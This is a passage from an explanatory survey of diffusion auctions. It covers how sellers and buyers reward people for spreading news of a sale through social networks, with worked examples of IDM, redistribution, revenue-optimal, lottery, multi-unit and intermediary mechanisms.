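None of the differences is negative, and under IDM they are all zero. IDM therefore earns the least of all critical diffusion mechanisms.

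Li and colleagues give an example in which the seller knows A, who bids 1, and B. B can invite C, D and E. C bids 4 and E bids 6. D and E can each invite F, who leads to the highest bidder, G. IDM pays B the best bid without F minus the best bid without B, 6 − 1 = 5, and leaves the seller 1. Another mechanism in the class deletes the smallest set of B's invitations that would keep F from hearing about the sale. These are the invitations to D and E, so the best remaining bid is C's 4 and B receives 4 − 1 = 3. F buys the object for 6 and the seller earns 3.

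*A Redistribution Framework for Diffusion Auctions* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the *threshold neighbourhood mechanism*. When the seller considers a buyer under this mechanism, it ignores everyone who heard of the sale through that buyer. In the network with buyers A to E, only A and D remain when the seller considers A. A's reward is then 4 − 4 = 0, B still wins and pays 5, and the seller earns 5 instead of 4. A now invites B and E only because doing so is free.

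Deleting more links also makes it easier for an early buyer to keep the object. If A's value were 4.50, A would be the highest bidder with E and B removed, and the threshold neighbourhood mechanism would sell to A for 4. IDM would still sell to B for 5 and pay A 1. The seller earns 4 under either rule, but the threshold neighbourhood mechanism gives the object to someone who values it at 4.50 instead of 6. Gu and colleagues note that IDM is the most efficient member of the class, so a seller who chooses another member gives up some efficiency for a chance of higher revenue. Every member is at least as efficient as a second-price auction among the seller's own acquaintances and raises at least as much revenue. Li and colleagues characterised all truthful diffusion auctions in 2020, and some of them fall outside this class.

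### When hardly anyone is critical

Zhang, Zhao and Zhang (2019), in *Incentivize Diffusion with Fair Rewards*, object that IDM rewards only critical nodes, which are very few in large social networks. Most people are a short chain of acquaintances apart, and when one route is closed, the news can usually reach them by another. Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to critical diffusion mechanisms in general.

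If D also knows B, C's critical sequence shrinks to B and C. IDM then sells to B for 5, and the seller keeps all of it. A and D receive nothing, although both invited B.

The rule is still truthful, since A cannot gain by staying silent. But A does not gain by inviting B either, so any effort or cost would make silence the better choice. A earns 1 only if D stays silent, because A is then critical again. The rule thus pays for an invitation only if nobody else would have made it. A cannot see the rest of the network and may reasonably guess that somebody else will pass the news on.

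Zhang, Zhao and Zhang's reply is the *fair diffusion mechanism*. It also rewards the go-betweens, meaning people who lie on some route between one critical node and the next without being critical themselves. Their worked example has the following bids:

- The best bid that does not depend on the first critical node is 7.
- Someone who does depend on that node, but is not on the way to the winner, bids 8.
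- Five go-betweens connect the first critical node to the winner, and the two highest of their bids are 11 and 10.
- The winner bids 13. One more buyer behind the winner bids 14, but misses out for the same reason as C.

Under IDM the winner pays 11, the first critical node receives 11 − 7 = 4, and the seller keeps 7. The fair diffusion mechanism calculates the critical node's reward as if the winner and all five go-betweens were absent, which gives 8 − 7 = 1. The remaining 3 goes into a pot for these six people. Each of them gets a sixth of what the pot would have been without that person. If either the winner or the go-between who bids 11 were absent, the price would be 10 and the pot 2, so each of these two gets 1/3. The other four get 1/2 each, because the pot would still be 3 without any one of them.

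The seller keeps the last 1/3 and earns 7.33, and seven buyers gain instead of two. Zhang, Zhao and Zhang prove that the seller never earns less than under IDM. As with the rebates for the heirs to the painting, a buyer's own bid doesn't affect the rebate that buyer gets.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, the proof of truthfulness assumes a buyer cannot hide a link to somebody who hears of the sale by another route, since that person would reveal it. If buyers could hide such links, a go-between could sometimes increase its own share by withholding an invitation, which would shrink the group that shares the pot. Second, the rule shares money only between one critical node and the next. In the network where D also knows B, A and D stand between the seller and the first critical node, so they would still get nothing.

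### Sharing the revenue with everybody

An owner who does not want a profit can reward people much more widely. Zhang, Zhao and Chen (2020), in *Redistribution Mechanism on Networks*, consider a charity giving something away or a government deciding which community should get a library. The ordinary rebate does not work here because inviting someone can reduce the inviter's own rebate. If the third heir to the painting invited a friend who values it at 10, four people would share and that heir's rebate would fall from 18.33 to 13.75.

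Their *network-based redistribution mechanism* makes each person's share proportional to the number of people who depend on that person for news of the sale. In their example, an owner knows three people, whose groups have 4, 8 and 4 members. The highest bidder is in the group of 8, and the highest bid outside that group is 10.

| Group | Share of all participants | Price if this group were absent | Reward to its first member |
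|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members | 4/16 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 8 members (contains the highest bidder) | 8/16 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 members | 4/16 | 8 | 2 |

The owner keeps 1.50 of the 10. Inside the large group, the price rises from 10 to 17. The first member's three invitees divide the increase of 7 by the same method, receiving 1, 5 and 1. The object goes to someone who values it at 18 and pays 17. If the owner had dealt only with the three people the owner knew, it would have gone to someone who values it at 7.

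Gu and colleagues generalise this idea, so that an owner can run any truthful diffusion auction and then return most of the revenue to the buyers. Their procedure divides the buyers into branches, each headed by someone who does not depend on any other buyer to hear about the sale. For each branch, the owner calculates what the auction would have earned without that branch and pays each of its members a fixed fraction of that amount.

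Suppose a buyer F, who values the object at 2 and whom the seller knows directly, joins buyers A to E. A's branch now has 4 of the 6 buyers, so its fractions add up to 4/6. If A had invited nobody, there would have been three buyers and A's fraction would have been 1/3. A keeps that 1/3 and, in this version, half of the extra 1/3 that its invitations brought in. The remaining 1/6 goes to B, C and E, who divide it in the same way.

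| Buyer | Gain under IDM | Revenue without the buyer's branch | Fraction | Money back | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7/72 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1/72 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 1/18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| F | 0 | 4 | 1/6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The owner returns 2.33 of its revenue of 4, and everybody gains something. No buyer can raise the amount its branch shares, because that amount is what the auction would earn without the branch. Inviting fewer people can only lower a buyer's fraction of it. The owner never runs a deficit if extra bidders never reduce the original auction's revenue. It returns almost all the revenue if there are many branches and each is a tiny part of the whole. With a fixed number of branches, some of the money may always be left over.

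When few people are critical, this procedure pays buyers for taking part rather than for inviting others. If no buyer depends on another to hear about the sale, each buyer is its own branch and all the fractions are equal. A buyer gets nothing extra for inviting someone who has another route to the sale. Rewards that grow with the number of people a buyer brings in also tempt buyers to invent invitees, which a later section covers.

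*Fair Diffusion Auctions* (Gu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a standard of fairness, the *Shapley value*. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the total value when it joins, averaged over all possible joining orders. Suppose the seller knows only A, who has no use for the object, and A knows B, who values it at 1. Whichever of them joins second adds 1, because only B values the object and the seller can reach B only through A. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2. IDM gives neither of them anything, because A passes the test in the first step with a bid of zero and keeps the object.

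An auction that paid buyers their Shapley values would not be truthful, because a buyer's Shapley value depends on its own bid. Gu, Ge and colleagues found that no earlier diffusion auction achieves any fixed fraction of the Shapley values. Their *permutation diffusion auction* is truthful and individually rational, and for *k* identical objects it achieves 1/(k + 1) of the Shapley values, or half for a single object.

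## What payment rules can achieve when invitations are part of the report

IDM is only one truthful diffusion auction, and a seller might do better with another. Myerson's lemma describes every truthful rule for a fixed list of bidders, but on a network its conditions no longer guarantee truthfulness. In the example of the last section, the seller knows A (who values the object at 3) and D (4), A knows E (5) and B (6), and B knows C (9). Selling to the highest bidder for its threshold is a monotone rule with the payments the lemma requires, so bidders would bid honestly. But B would not invite C, because B could then win the object and pay 5.

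The lemma assumes the other bids are fixed, but here a buyer can remove some of them by not inviting other buyers. A buyer's threshold therefore depends on whom it invites. Under IDM, A would win with any bid above 4 if it invited nobody, because D would be its only rival. If A invites B and E, it needs to bid more than 5, because it must also outbid E. So A has a reason not to invite them unless it receives something for losing.

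### Five conditions for a truthful diffusion auction

In 2020 Li and colleagues worked out exactly which payments solve this problem. Let r be the set of people a buyer knows and r′ the subset the buyer invites. Let v\*(r′) be the buyer's threshold with those invitations, win(r′) what the buyer pays if it wins, and lose(r′) what it pays if it loses. A negative payment means the seller pays the buyer. The auction is truthful if and only if the first four conditions below hold, and it is also individually rational if and only if the fifth does.

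1. With the same invitations, a winner who bids more still wins, for the same reason as in Myerson's lemma.
2. Neither win(r′) nor lose(r′) depends on the buyer's own bid. If some winning bids were cheaper than others, every winner would choose the cheapest.
3. win(r′) − lose(r′) = v\*(r′). A buyer whose value equals its threshold must be indifferent between winning and losing. If the difference were larger, that buyer would bid less in order to lose. If it were smaller, someone with a slightly lower value would overbid in order to win.
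4. Neither payment rises when the buyer invites more people. If one did, the buyer would leave somebody out.
5. lose(∅) ≤ 0, so a loser who invited nobody never pays. This is the worst position an honest bidder can be in, because by the fourth condition further invitations cannot make it pay more.

The first four conditions are also enough for truthfulness. Under the third condition, a buyer that bids honestly gets the larger of v − win(r) and −lose(r). A false report gives it v − win(r′) or −lose(r′), and under the fourth condition neither is larger than the corresponding value when the buyer sends all its invitations.

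Li and colleagues note that the argument covers other settings in which people can hide something but not invent it. One is an auction that runs over time, where a bidder can pretend to arrive later or leave earlier than they really do, but not to arrive earlier or leave later.

### The most a seller can charge

The conditions also put a ceiling on each payment. A buyer who invites nobody pays at most v\*(∅) for winning, by the third and fifth conditions. By the fourth, inviting people cannot raise that price, so win(r) ≤ v\*(∅). The third condition then gives

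lose(r) = win(r) − v\*(r) ≤ v\*(∅) − v\*(r)

The seller can reach both ceilings at once if inviting more people never lowers a buyer's threshold. Li and colleagues call a selection rule monotone on a network if it has this property as well as the usual one, so that a winner still wins after bidding more or inviting fewer people. For every such rule the best payments are therefore

- a winner pays v\*(∅), the threshold it would have had if it had invited nobody;
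- a loser pays v\*(∅) − v\*(r), which is zero or negative.

Under this selection rule, each buyer pays the most that truthfulness and individual rationality allow, so no other payments that meet these conditions bring the seller more, whatever the reports.

For A, v\*(∅) is 4 and v\*(r) is 5, so A pays 4 − 5 = −1. That is, it receives 1, the same reward that IDM gives it. If A valued the object at 5.50, it would win, pay 4 and gain 1.50. With a value of exactly 5, it gains 1 whether or not it wins. More generous payments would also be truthful. The seller could raise A's reward to 2 if it also lowered A's price for winning to 3, but the seller would earn less.

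### Why an efficient diffusion auction can lose money

Suppose the seller knows only X, who has no use for the object, and X knows Y, who values it at 1. *Characterizations of Network Auctions and Generalizations of VCG* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show that no truthful and individually rational diffusion auction can be both efficient and free of deficits.

An efficient rule sells to Y, who pays nothing because any bid above zero would win. X's threshold is 0 if it stays silent, because it is then the only bidder, and 1 if it invites Y. The rule must therefore pay X at least 1 − 0 = 1, but the seller has no income to cover this. X can secure nearly this much by inviting Y and reporting that it values the object at 0.99. A bidder who really valued it at 0.99 could have stayed silent and taken it for nothing, so the rule must pay at least 0.99 to anyone who reports this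 value.

Li and colleagues derive the same theorem from the upper limit on payments. When the highest bidder always wins, the VCG payments are the highest possible. So whenever VCG runs a deficit, every other efficient, truthful and individually rational rule runs one at least as large. In the network with buyers A to E, the seller loses at least 3 under any such rule.

Giving up a little efficiency does not rule out a deficit. If a fixed rule guarantees that the winner's value is always at least a tenth of the highest, then in the example with X and Y, X can win against Y only with a bid of at least 0.1, but alone it would win with any positive bid. The seller therefore owes X at least 0.1 and still collects nothing from Y. The same argument works for any fraction, however small, so a seller who refuses to risk a deficit must accept that the object may go to someone whose value is a tiny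 fraction of the highest, as it would under IDM, which would give it to X.

### Efficient sales that tolerate overbidding

A seller who insists on efficiency without a deficit can relax the demand for honest bids. *The groupwise-pivotal referral auction* (Jeong and Lee, 2024) describes an auction that always sells to the highest bidder. Each buyer still does best by inviting everyone, and no buyer gains by bidding below their value, but some gain by bidding above it. If the bidders know one another's values, the outcome is in the core. *Mechanisms with referrals* (2016) had already proposed a rule with the same two guarantees, provided that extra participants never reduce the total value and that each adds less to it as their number grows.

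For a single object, the groupwise-pivotal auction uses IDM's payment formula but lets the chain of resales continue to the highest bidder. Xiao and colleagues propose an alternative, the *participation VCG mechanism*. It pays each loser the difference between the highest bid when that buyer takes part but invites nobody and the highest bid when it stays away. The table shows what the buyers in the example pay under the three efficient rules, where D and E pay nothing.

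| Buyer | Value | VCG | Groupwise-pivotal | Participation VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 6 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| C (wins) | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Seller's revenue | | −3 | 4 | 5 |

Xiao and colleagues prove that the participation VCG mechanism earns the most of all efficient and individually rational rules under which nobody gains by underbidding or by hiding people. It does so by paying people only what they could have gained without inviting anyone. B could have kept C out, bought the object for 5 and gained 1, so B receives 1. A could not have gained anything that way, so A receives nothing, even though C would not have heard of the sale without A.

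Overbidding is a serious weakness of both rules. If B bids 8.90, C has to pay 8.90 and B receives 3.90 instead of 1. B takes no risk, since if its bid exceeded C's, B would win, pay 5 and still gain 1. But the object would then go to B, who values it less than C, and the rule would lose the efficiency that justified it. Overbidding is a risk only for some buyers, such as D, who would have to pay 9 for an object worth 4 to it if it won.

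### Revenue when the seller knows the likely values

If the seller knows how values are distributed, it can aim for the highest expected revenue. No diffusion auction can earn more in expectation than Myerson's auction would earn from the same buyers if the seller knew them all, because a seller who knew them could imitate any diffusion auction. *Optimal Diffusion Auctions* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhao, 2023) shows how to reach this limit for any one number of buyers *k* that the seller picks in advance.

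- If fewer than *k* buyers come, the seller keeps the object.
- If exactly *k* come, it runs Myerson's auction among them.
- If more come, it looks for a buyer who could have cut the number to *k* by leaving people out and would then have won. There is at most one such buyer. That buyer wins and pays the lowest price it could have obtained in this way. If there is no such buyer, the seller keeps the object.

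Suppose values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and the seller picks *k* = 5. All five buyers come, the best reserve price is 5, and C wins and pays 6. B no longer gains by hiding C, because with four buyers there is no sale. But the seller earns nothing if one of the five is away.

Zhang, Zheng and Zhao prove that no auction reaches the limit on every network, because it would have to run Myerson's auction among whoever came, and B would hide C again. They therefore propose selling to the buyer closest to the seller among those who would each win Myerson's auction if they invited nobody. When the buyers form a line, the rule offers the object to each in turn at the reserve price, whereas IDM earns nothing. If all values come from the same distribution, the rule earns at least a share of the limit equal to the reserve price divided by the highest possible value. This guaranteed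 share is one half for values spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it can be much lower when high values are rare.

This rule favours buyers near the seller. Suppose the seller knows two people, one of whom can invite a very large crowd, and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average revenue approaches 5/6, because the person with the crowd often wins before the seller hears from anyone else. If the seller ignored both acquaintances and sold only to the crowd, the average would approach 1. A milder remedy is to raise the reserve price for people close to the seller. In simulations with 50 to 300 buyers, adding 0.2 for the seller's acquaintances and 0.1 for those people's acquaintances earned more than adding 0.1 for the seller's acquaintances alone, and both earned more than the original rule.

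*Optimal Referral Auction Design* (Bhattacharya, Dave and colleagues, 2022) describes an auction for tree-shaped networks in which the seller can favour some branches by raising each branch's best bid to a power fixed beforehand. In its example, one branch has a best bid of 750 and a power of 1, and the best bid elsewhere is 9, with a power of 3. The 9 counts as 9³ = 729, so the first branch wins and pays 729. IDM would have earned the seller 9. The gain depends on how well the seller guesses the bidders' values when setting the powers. If the best bid in the first branch had been 700, the other branch would have won and paid about 8.9.

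They also look for the best auction when all values come from the same distribution. Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Revenue Maximization for Diffusion Auctions*, object that this auction discourages invitations because it treats a branch as one bidder whose value is the highest in the branch. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder who invites nobody faces a reserve price of 0.50, while the head of a branch of four faces 0.67.

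Huang and colleagues propose adding a single reserve price to IDM. The price that maximises expected revenue would break truthfulness, so they use a simpler formula. If the seller knows ρ buyers directly, IDM with this reserve earns at least 1 − 1/ρ of the limit on any network, or 90% with ten acquaintances. With only one acquaintance, IDM alone earns nothing and the bound guarantees no revenue from adding the reserve. The incentive claim is less firm than the revenue bound, because the paper first states that the reserve keeps IDM truthful but later claims this only for "many realistic cases".

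### Selling by lottery

The argument that no share of the highest value can be guaranteed assumed that the reports alone determine the winner. Bhattacharya and colleagues extended the conditions for truthfulness to auctions that use randomness to pick the winner. Myerson's integral formula then gives the average payment for a fixed set of invitations. If inviting more people lowers a buyer's chance of winning, the seller must pay that buyer at least enough to cover the loss.

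In one example, the seller knows three buyers with values of 4, 6 and 9, and the buyer with the value of 4 can invite two more, with values of 10 and 12. That buyer receives 2 if it invites no one and 11/3 if it invites them both. The difference, 5/3, is the most it could lose, whatever its value, from the newcomers reducing its chance of winning.

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues used a lottery to get round the problem of the line, assuming that all values lie between 0 and a known maximum, set to 1. Each later buyer's chance of winning is the amount by which its bid exceeds the highest earlier bid, or zero if it doesn't. The first buyer wins with the remaining probability. If another buyer wins, it pays the first buyer the average of its own bid and the highest earlier bid. For the earlier line of four buyers with values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, the result is as follows.

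| Place in the line | Value | Chance of winning | Price if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

The winner's expected value is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72. Under IDM it would be 0.2.

Honesty is each buyer's best strategy. Suppose the probability of winning is divided into thin slices, numbered by height from 0 to 1, and the first buyer starts with all of them. Each slice between the first buyer's bid and the highest bid is sold to the first person in the line whose bid reaches that height, at a price equal to the height. The first buyer's bid only decides where selling starts, so it does best to bid its true value and sell the slices priced above that. Later buyers do best to buy slices only up to their own value. Inviting more people can only add potential buyers for the slices, so the first buyer's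 expected gain rises from 0.2 to 0.52 when the news reaches the other three.

If the highest value is *v*, the expected value of the winner is at least v²/2. That is half of the best possible result when *v* is 1 but only a twentieth when *v* is 0.1, so this rule does not guarantee a fixed share of the best result either. Honesty gives buyers their highest payoff on average, which is enough for those who do not mind risk. The seller earns nothing when the network is a line.

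On other networks, the seller first puts the buyers in a random order, with each buyer placed after anyone they depend on to hear of the sale. It then applies the rule for a line and charges the first buyer an extra h²/2, where *h* is the highest bid among those who would have heard of the sale without that buyer. Suppose the seller knows two people with values of 0.3 and 0, and the one with 0.3 knows somebody with a value of 0.9. If the seller's two acquaintances are equally likely to come first, the winner's expected value is about 0.65 and the seller earns 0.20 on average. IDM would give the object for free to the person who values it at 0.3. But IDM earns more if several buyers with high values know the seller directly. With bids of 0.9 and 0.8, it collects 0.8, while the lottery collects at most 0.405.

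### Several objects

The problem is harder when a seller has several identical objects and each buyer wants one. *Selling Multiple Items via Social Networks* (2019) extended IDM to this case and included a proof that the extension, GIDM, is truthful. A second mechanism, DNA-MU, was proposed in 2020. Neither turned out to be truthful. *Combinatorial Procurement Auction in Social Networks* (2022) traces both failures to selection rules that are not monotone.

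A simplified rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a seller with two objects knows P, who values one at 8, and Q, who values one at 5. P can invite R, who values one at 4, and R can invite S, who values one at 10. The seller gives each branch one object for each of the two highest bidders it contains. Within a branch, as under IDM, a buyer keeps an object if they would be next in line for it without the people they invited.

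If everybody sends invitations, the top two are S and P, so both objects go to P's branch. P keeps one and R gets the other. If R hides S, the top two are P and Q, and R gets nothing. R wins only because it invited S, even though Q values the object more. The payment formula for monotone rules would charge R 5, the threshold it would have had without inviting anyone. R would then lose 1 by being honest, so it would rather hide S. To keep R honest, the seller would have to give it the object for free.

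GIDM also divides the network into branches and allocates objects branch by branch. In the counterexample of *Multi-unit Auction over a Social Network* (2023), a seller has four objects, and the four highest bidders all heard of the sale through the same buyer. If everybody is honest, all four objects go to that buyer's branch. If one of the four bidders hides its contacts, one object goes to a buyer outside the branch. A bidder can therefore change how many objects its rivals compete for by hiding its own contacts.

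Later mechanisms avoid this by limiting what a buyer's invitations can influence.

- LDM-Tree, from *Diffusion Multi-unit Auctions with Diminishing Marginal Utility Buyers* (2022), arranges the buyers in layers by distance from the seller and keeps competition within a layer. It also allows buyers to want several objects, each worth less to them than the one before.
- MUDAN, from *Multi-unit Auction over a Social Network*, sells the objects one after another while the news spreads. Inviting more people improves a buyer's chance of getting one. Its efficiency guarantee covers only the buyers whom the seller reaches before the objects run out.
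- Zhang and colleagues deal the buyers out at random onto several lines, each headed by one of the seller's acquaintances, and run their lottery on each line. With two objects and the three buyers valued at 0.3, 0 and 0.9, the expected total value is about 0.89, compared with 0.75 under MUDAN and a possible 1.2.

Running the single-object lottery twice instead would not be truthful, because a buyer at the front could bid low to avoid winning the first round and collect rewards from both.

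When buyers want combinations of different objects, a buyer could leave out its neighbours and report their wishes as its own, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Combinatorial Diffusion Auction Design*. It cannot do this when each buyer names a single number. Their method chooses some buyers as distributors without looking at their bids and assigns each a bundle. It then sells each bundle through a single-object diffusion auction among the people who depend on that distributor to hear about the sale. Buyers outside the trade determine the prices. The method is truthful and never causes a deficit, but fixing the bundles before these auctions limits how well the objects can match what people want.

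Two published proofs had failed, so checking such rules by computer is an obvious step. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and Perrussel, 2025) provides a formal language for describing a network, its buyers and what sellers pay for invitations, along with procedures for testing whether statements in that language are true. In one example, a seller has a budget of 5 and a best offer of 2. It pays one buyer the whole budget to invite a friend who offers 9, which raises its total from 7 to 9 but leaves no money to reach an even richer buyer. With several sellers, the procedures can test whether their choices form an equilibrium. But they examine one network at a time, with values already known, so they do not test whether buyers would bid honestly on every network, which is where the proof for GIDM went wrong.

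## Paying intermediaries with costs of their own, in sales and in procurement

The buyers in the last two sections wanted the object themselves, so they risked losing it by inviting someone else. Many intermediaries, such as dealers, online platforms and freight companies, have no use for the object. They link sellers to customers, and each sale they handle costs them something. In *Customer Sharing in Economic Networks with Costs*, Li, Hao and colleagues study a seller with one object and a network of such intermediaries. Each intermediary has its own customers and knows some other intermediaries. It can hide these contacts from the seller, but it does not bid, and the seller knows its cost of handling the sale.

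### The customer sharing mechanism

In their example, the seller has two customers of its own, who value the object at 4 and 1, and knows two intermediaries, A and B. Handling the sale costs A nothing and costs B 10. A's customers value the object at 5 and 7, and B's only customer values it at 11. A and B both know a third intermediary, E, with a cost of 1 and customers who value the object at 9 and 10.

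The efficient trade goes through A and E to the customer whose value is 10, for a total value of 10 − 0 − 1 = 9. Without A, the best sale would be to the seller's own customer for 4. A therefore adds 5 to the total value, and under VCG the seller would pay A the full 5.

The *customer sharing mechanism* keeps the efficient trade but pays intermediaries less. For each intermediary, the seller finds the *threshold neighbourhood*, the smallest group of that intermediary's contacts whose removal would send the object to a different customer. A's group is just E. If A had not told E, A's own customer, who values the object at 7, would have won, so A receives 7 − 4 = 3. E's group is just the winning customer. Without that customer, E's other customer would win, for a total value of 9 − 1 = 8. Without E, the total would be 7. E therefore receives 8 − 7 = 1, plus 1 for its cost. Customers pay their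 VCG price.

| | VCG | Customer sharing mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Winning customer pays | 9 | 9 |
| A receives | 5 | 3 |
| E receives, including its cost of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Seller keeps | 1 | 4 |

A seller who held a second-price auction among its own customers would earn 1. Li and colleagues prove that the customer sharing mechanism never earns the seller less than such an auction.

They first tried adding costs to IDM, the mechanism that rewards only critical nodes, and this worked when the network was a tree. In the example, this approach fails because E could also have heard of the sale from B, so A is not critical for the winner and gains nothing. If A hides E, the trade through B becomes too expensive, A's own customer wins, and A gains 5 − 4 = 1. So a route can affect the cost of the trade even when the news can travel another way.

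Under the customer sharing mechanism, hiding E would lower A's gain from 3 to 1. In general, an intermediary's reward depends on the best sale that remains after the seller removes that intermediary's threshold neighbourhood. If the intermediary hides some contacts, the hidden contacts and those the seller then removes together include the original threshold neighbourhood, so the best remaining sale cannot improve.

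### The critical neighbourhood auction

*Multi-Unit Diffusion Auctions with Intermediaries* (Li, Hao and Zhao, 2022) extends the idea to a seller with several identical objects and customers who each want one. The costs are now on the links between agents, and the seller covers them.

In their example, the seller has three objects. After subtracting costs, the best possible sales are worth the following:

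- 28 and 10, through A and then D;
- 12 and 7, through B;
- 11, through B and then E;
- 4, through A.

The efficient choice is to make the sales worth 28, 12 and 11, for a total of 51. Without B, the best three sales would be worth 28, 10 and 4, so VCG pays B 51 − 42 = 9. It pays A and D 21 each, because either of them could block the sale worth 28.

The *critical neighbourhood auction* makes the same three sales but pays smaller rewards. It bases them on the value of the third-best sale instead of the total, and it excludes each intermediary's most important contacts, which are those to whom the intermediary passes an object and all the other intermediaries it knows. For B, that leaves one customer, whose purchase would be worth 7. The third-best sale is worth 4 without B and 7 if B tells only this customer, so B receives 3.

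| | VCG | Critical neighbourhood auction |
|---|---|---|
| The three winning customers pay | 34 | 34 |
| A receives | 21 | 0 |
| B receives | 9 | 3 |
| C (another intermediary) receives | 0 | 0 |
| D receives | 21 | 3 |
| E receives | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of the trades | 4 | 4 |
| Seller's result | −22 | 24 |

If the seller sold only to its own customers, it would earn 3. Li and colleagues prove that the auction always earns at least as much as either VCG or a sale without intermediaries.

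The most valuable sale passes through A, but A gets nothing whether or not it tells D about the sale. Li and colleagues require only that, for each intermediary, there is some possible market where it would gain from sharing. Without this requirement, a rule that paid every intermediary a flat fee of 1 would count as truthful, although no intermediary would gain by sharing.

*Extended Abstract of Diffusion Auction Design with Transaction Costs* (Li, Hao and Zhao, 2024) describes a family of such auctions. The seller chooses how much weight each sale gets in the rewards and which contacts to ignore. In the paper's version of the critical neighbourhood auction, only the best sale counts. In the example, no intermediary would then receive anything and the seller would earn 30. Choosing an auction from the family therefore partly means choosing between more revenue and a stronger incentive to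 share.

### Why the deficit disappears

*Efficiency in Truthful Auctions via a Social Network* (2019) proved that a truthful, individually rational and efficient auction of a single object can run a deficit when the inviters also bid. In the earlier example of X and Y, the seller had to compensate X because X could have won by keeping quiet about Y.

An intermediary has no such chance to give up. If X has no use for the object and cannot bid, it earns nothing by staying silent, so a reward of zero is enough to keep it honest. The seller can give the object to Y for nothing and pay X nothing. Li and colleagues explain that VCG overpays intermediaries because it pays them for bidding honestly as well as for passing on the news, although they do not bid. For an intermediary, truthfulness requires only that its reward never fall when it shares with more people.

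This solution assumes that the seller knows the intermediaries' costs, which Li and colleagues consider realistic for published commissions, shipping or electricity. If costs are private, a line of one seller, one intermediary and one customer is equivalent to the trade between a seller and a buyer in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, and the deficit returns. The solution also assumes that intermediaries cannot bid. A dealer who could buy the object and resell it would have a value for it, like any other buyer.

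### Passing on a request to buy

A buyer looking for sellers has the same problem in reverse, since each seller who passes on the request brings in competitors. Singer's rule, which hires the cheapest sellers and pays each at most an equal share of the budget, gives sellers a reason not to pass it on. In the earlier example, the budget is 12 and the sellers' costs are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. If the buyer knows only the first seller, and the others can hear of the request only from that seller, the first seller receives 4 if it passes the request on and 12 if it does not.

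Liu, Wu and colleagues show in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms Over Graphs* that this can greatly reduce what a buyer gets for its budget. Suppose 13 sellers stand in a line, each with a cost of 1, and the buyer again has 12 to spend. A buyer who knew the costs could hire 12 of them. If the first seller keeps quiet, the buyer can reach no one else, and any rule with a guarantee has to hire that seller at any cost up to 12. The seller therefore receives 12 and gains 11. To make it pass on the request, the buyer must let it gain 11 in that case too. Hiring it would then take the whole budget. If the buyer doesn't hire it, 1 is left, which is enough for one other seller, so the buyer gets one item instead of 12 either way.

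Liu and colleagues therefore assume that each seller's cost is tiny compared with the budget, and that the buyer knows an upper limit on the number of sellers. Sellers report their costs and their neighbours. The buyer lists the sellers from nearest to farthest and splits the budget equally among several phases. Each phase has twice as many places as the one before, at half the price. In their example, a budget of 32 and a limit of 16 sellers give four phases, with 8 to spend in each.

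| Phase | Sellers wanted | Price for each | Sellers hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | B |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | C, E |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | D, I, J, L |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | none, because too few accept |

The buyer hires seven sellers for 24. No seller can improve its position by hiding neighbours, because its place in the list depends only on people nearer to the buyer, and its price is fixed before its turn comes. Sellers get no payment for referrals, but they can still gain by inviting others, because a phase hires nobody unless enough sellers accept its price. The buyer always gets at least 1/(2(log₂ *N* + 1)) of what it could get if it knew the costs, where *N* is the upper limit on the number of sellers. This fraction is a tenth when *N* is 16.

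In *Combinatorial Procurement Auction in Social Networks*, the buyer also deals with the nearest suppliers first, then moves outwards one layer of the network at a time. It can do every task itself at a known cost. Suppliers cannot change who is in their own layer or in nearer ones, so paying each winner its threshold within the layer is truthful.

In the paper's example, a buyer needs ten goods that it could make itself for 69.

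| Supplier | Layer | What its goods would cost the buyer to make | Supplier's cost | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 38 | 12 | 23 |
| Second | 1 | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Third | 2 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Buyer makes the last good | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 69 | 31 | 50 |

The buyer saves 19, all of it from the two suppliers it already knew. The third supplier joined through an invitation and was the only one in its layer worth hiring, so it receives what the buyer would have spent on making the good. The invitation lowers the cost of the work by 5 but doesn't change the buyer's bill. Invitations lower the bill only when they bring in suppliers who compete with each other within a layer.

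In the paper's simulations with identical goods, the layered rule always cost the buyer less than VCG among the buyer's immediate neighbours. VCG across the whole network cost even less on average. But with few suppliers, the buyer's total payment under network-wide VCG varied widely and could exceed the buyer's own cost of doing the work, the same kind of deficit that VCG causes in sales.

In *A Mechanism for Multi-unit Multi-item Commodity Allocation in Economic Networks*, Mishra, Moustafa and Ren pay sellers for referrals. Each seller reports the quantity it can supply, a unit price for selling everything it offers, a higher unit price for selling less, and its neighbours. The request then travels outwards, with each seller passing on only the part it cannot fill. The sellers form groups, starting with those farthest from the buyer, and each group leader adds its members' supplies to its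 own. The buyer chooses a single leader who can fill the whole order. The sellers between the buyer and that leader share rewards based on how much their invitations change the buyer's price.

In simulations with five kinds of goods, this method cost the buyer less than buying only from its neighbours or paying a fixed reward for each referral. The cost fell as the request spread further, up to the point where sellers had offered three times the quantity needed. It was higher at five times the quantity needed, possibly because longer chains mean more rewards.

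### Rewards fixed in advance

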